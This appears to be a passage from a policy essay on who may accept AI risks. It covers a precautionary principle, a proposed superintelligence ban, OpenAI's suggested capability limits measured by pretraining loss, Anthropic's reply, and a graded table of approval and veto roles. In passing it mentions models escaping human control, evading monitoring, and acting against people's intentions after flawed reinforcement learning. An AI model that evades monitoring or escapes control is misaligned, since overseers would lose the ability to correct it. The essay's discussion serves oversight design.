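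Settling who has the authority to accept risks doesn't determine which risks they should accept. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which builds on John Rawls's work, describes when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and face possible outcomes they can't accept under the other options.

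A model that might escape human control plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. People disagree about how much the gains matter. Someone with an incurable disease may care enormously about a drug that AI could discover next year. The argument for caution is stronger if slower development would bring most of the same benefits later, though that would still be too late for some patients.

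Others think that nobody should have the authority to accept certain risks. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it forbids its members to develop such weapons and gives no official the power to license an exception.

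A ban on superintelligent models would prevent a company or president from talking themselves into a terrible risk. But someone would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent, and that person would face the same commercial and political pressure as an acceptance authority. A permanent ban would also apply even if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems. A ban that a legislature could lift only after a public vote would avoid the problem of permanence and keep the decision away from companies.

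### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a middle course between a ban and company discretion. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The main attraction of shared limits is that a cautious company would not fall behind by obeying them.

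OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. "Pretraining loss" is the logarithm of perplexity, measured after a model has learned from a large body of text but before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers and completed tasks.

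OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed loss as a measure the week before, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

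*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives his examples, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

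Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by altering training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

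The comparison with o3 is a convincing reason not to use loss alone. Kaplan's wider set of measures is closer to the hazard, but it would be harder for rivals to agree on and easier to dispute near a limit. Either company might also favour a measure that suits its next model, so neither should choose the measure alone.

A better measure would still leave most of the problem unsolved. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, Altman had called at the UN Security Council for countries to adopt shared standards, but if nobody checked compliance with the limits, each company would still have the authority to accept its own risks.

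### A graded scheme

These proposals work better as layers than as alternatives. The table below sketches how they could apply to three hazards. The independent board committee comes from the September accord, outside verification and approval from the MONITOR Act, and government evaluators from the SAFE AI Act. The limit in the last row follows OpenAI's proposal and adds Kaplan's broader measures.

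| Hazard | Who checks the evidence | Who accepts the residual risk | Who else can refuse | When acceptance ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's AI assistant pays refunds it shouldn't | Safety staff outside the product team | The head of the product team, by name | The company's safety lead | When its tools or payment limits change |
| A model helps criminals shut down hospitals | A verification organisation that the regulator assigns | The chief executive, after review by independent directors | The regulator, by withholding approval | At each significant new version, or after six months |
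| A model automates AI research and escapes human control | Government evaluators, starting before internal use | A named minister, within a capability limit set by the legislature | The chief executive, the board and the regulator | When the model reaches the next limit, or its safeguards weaken |

The product team can accept the refund risk because the shop bears most of the loss and can repay customers. For the cyberattack hazard, the company remains responsible but can't decide alone to proceed. In the last row, the government decides whether the public may face the risk, but the company can still decline to build the model. Because the power to accept is separate from the power to refuse, an ill-informed minister can't force a worried developer to go ahead.

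Giving more reviewers the power to refuse a model helps only if they reach their own judgements. Suppose a dangerous model must get past a board, a verification organisation and a regulator, and each would refuse it 60% of the time. If their judgements are independent, it gets past all three 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading test results, the figure could be close to 40%. Adding reviewers also increases the chance of refusing a safe model. If each wrongly refuses one safe model in ten, independently of the others, at least one of them will refuse a safe model about 27% of the time.

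The boundaries between levels would cause trouble, as they do in defence. A company that wants to avoid the regulator could describe a cyberattack hazard as an ordinary product fault. The regulator should therefore decide each hazard's level, based on the worst credible accident assuming no safeguards. Even then, it will miss hazards that the company has not noticed or chooses not to report.

The highest level of authority would probably fail first. A minister who fears that another country is about to gain a decisive lead has a strong reason to accept almost any risk, and the armed forces may want the model too. Anthropic sends decisions that depend heavily on competitors to its board and trustees, but a national government has nobody above it. An agreement between countries could reduce this pressure if each could verify that the others were keeping to its limits. Inspectors would need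 access to the largest data centres and training records, which governments might refuse on security grounds.

Even a government that behaved well could not accept the risk for people abroad, stop a foreign developer, or withdraw a model whose weights were already public. The minister could therefore sign for only part of the risk from the third hazard. The rest of the entry should stay open, with the missing agreement of other countries recorded as unfinished work.
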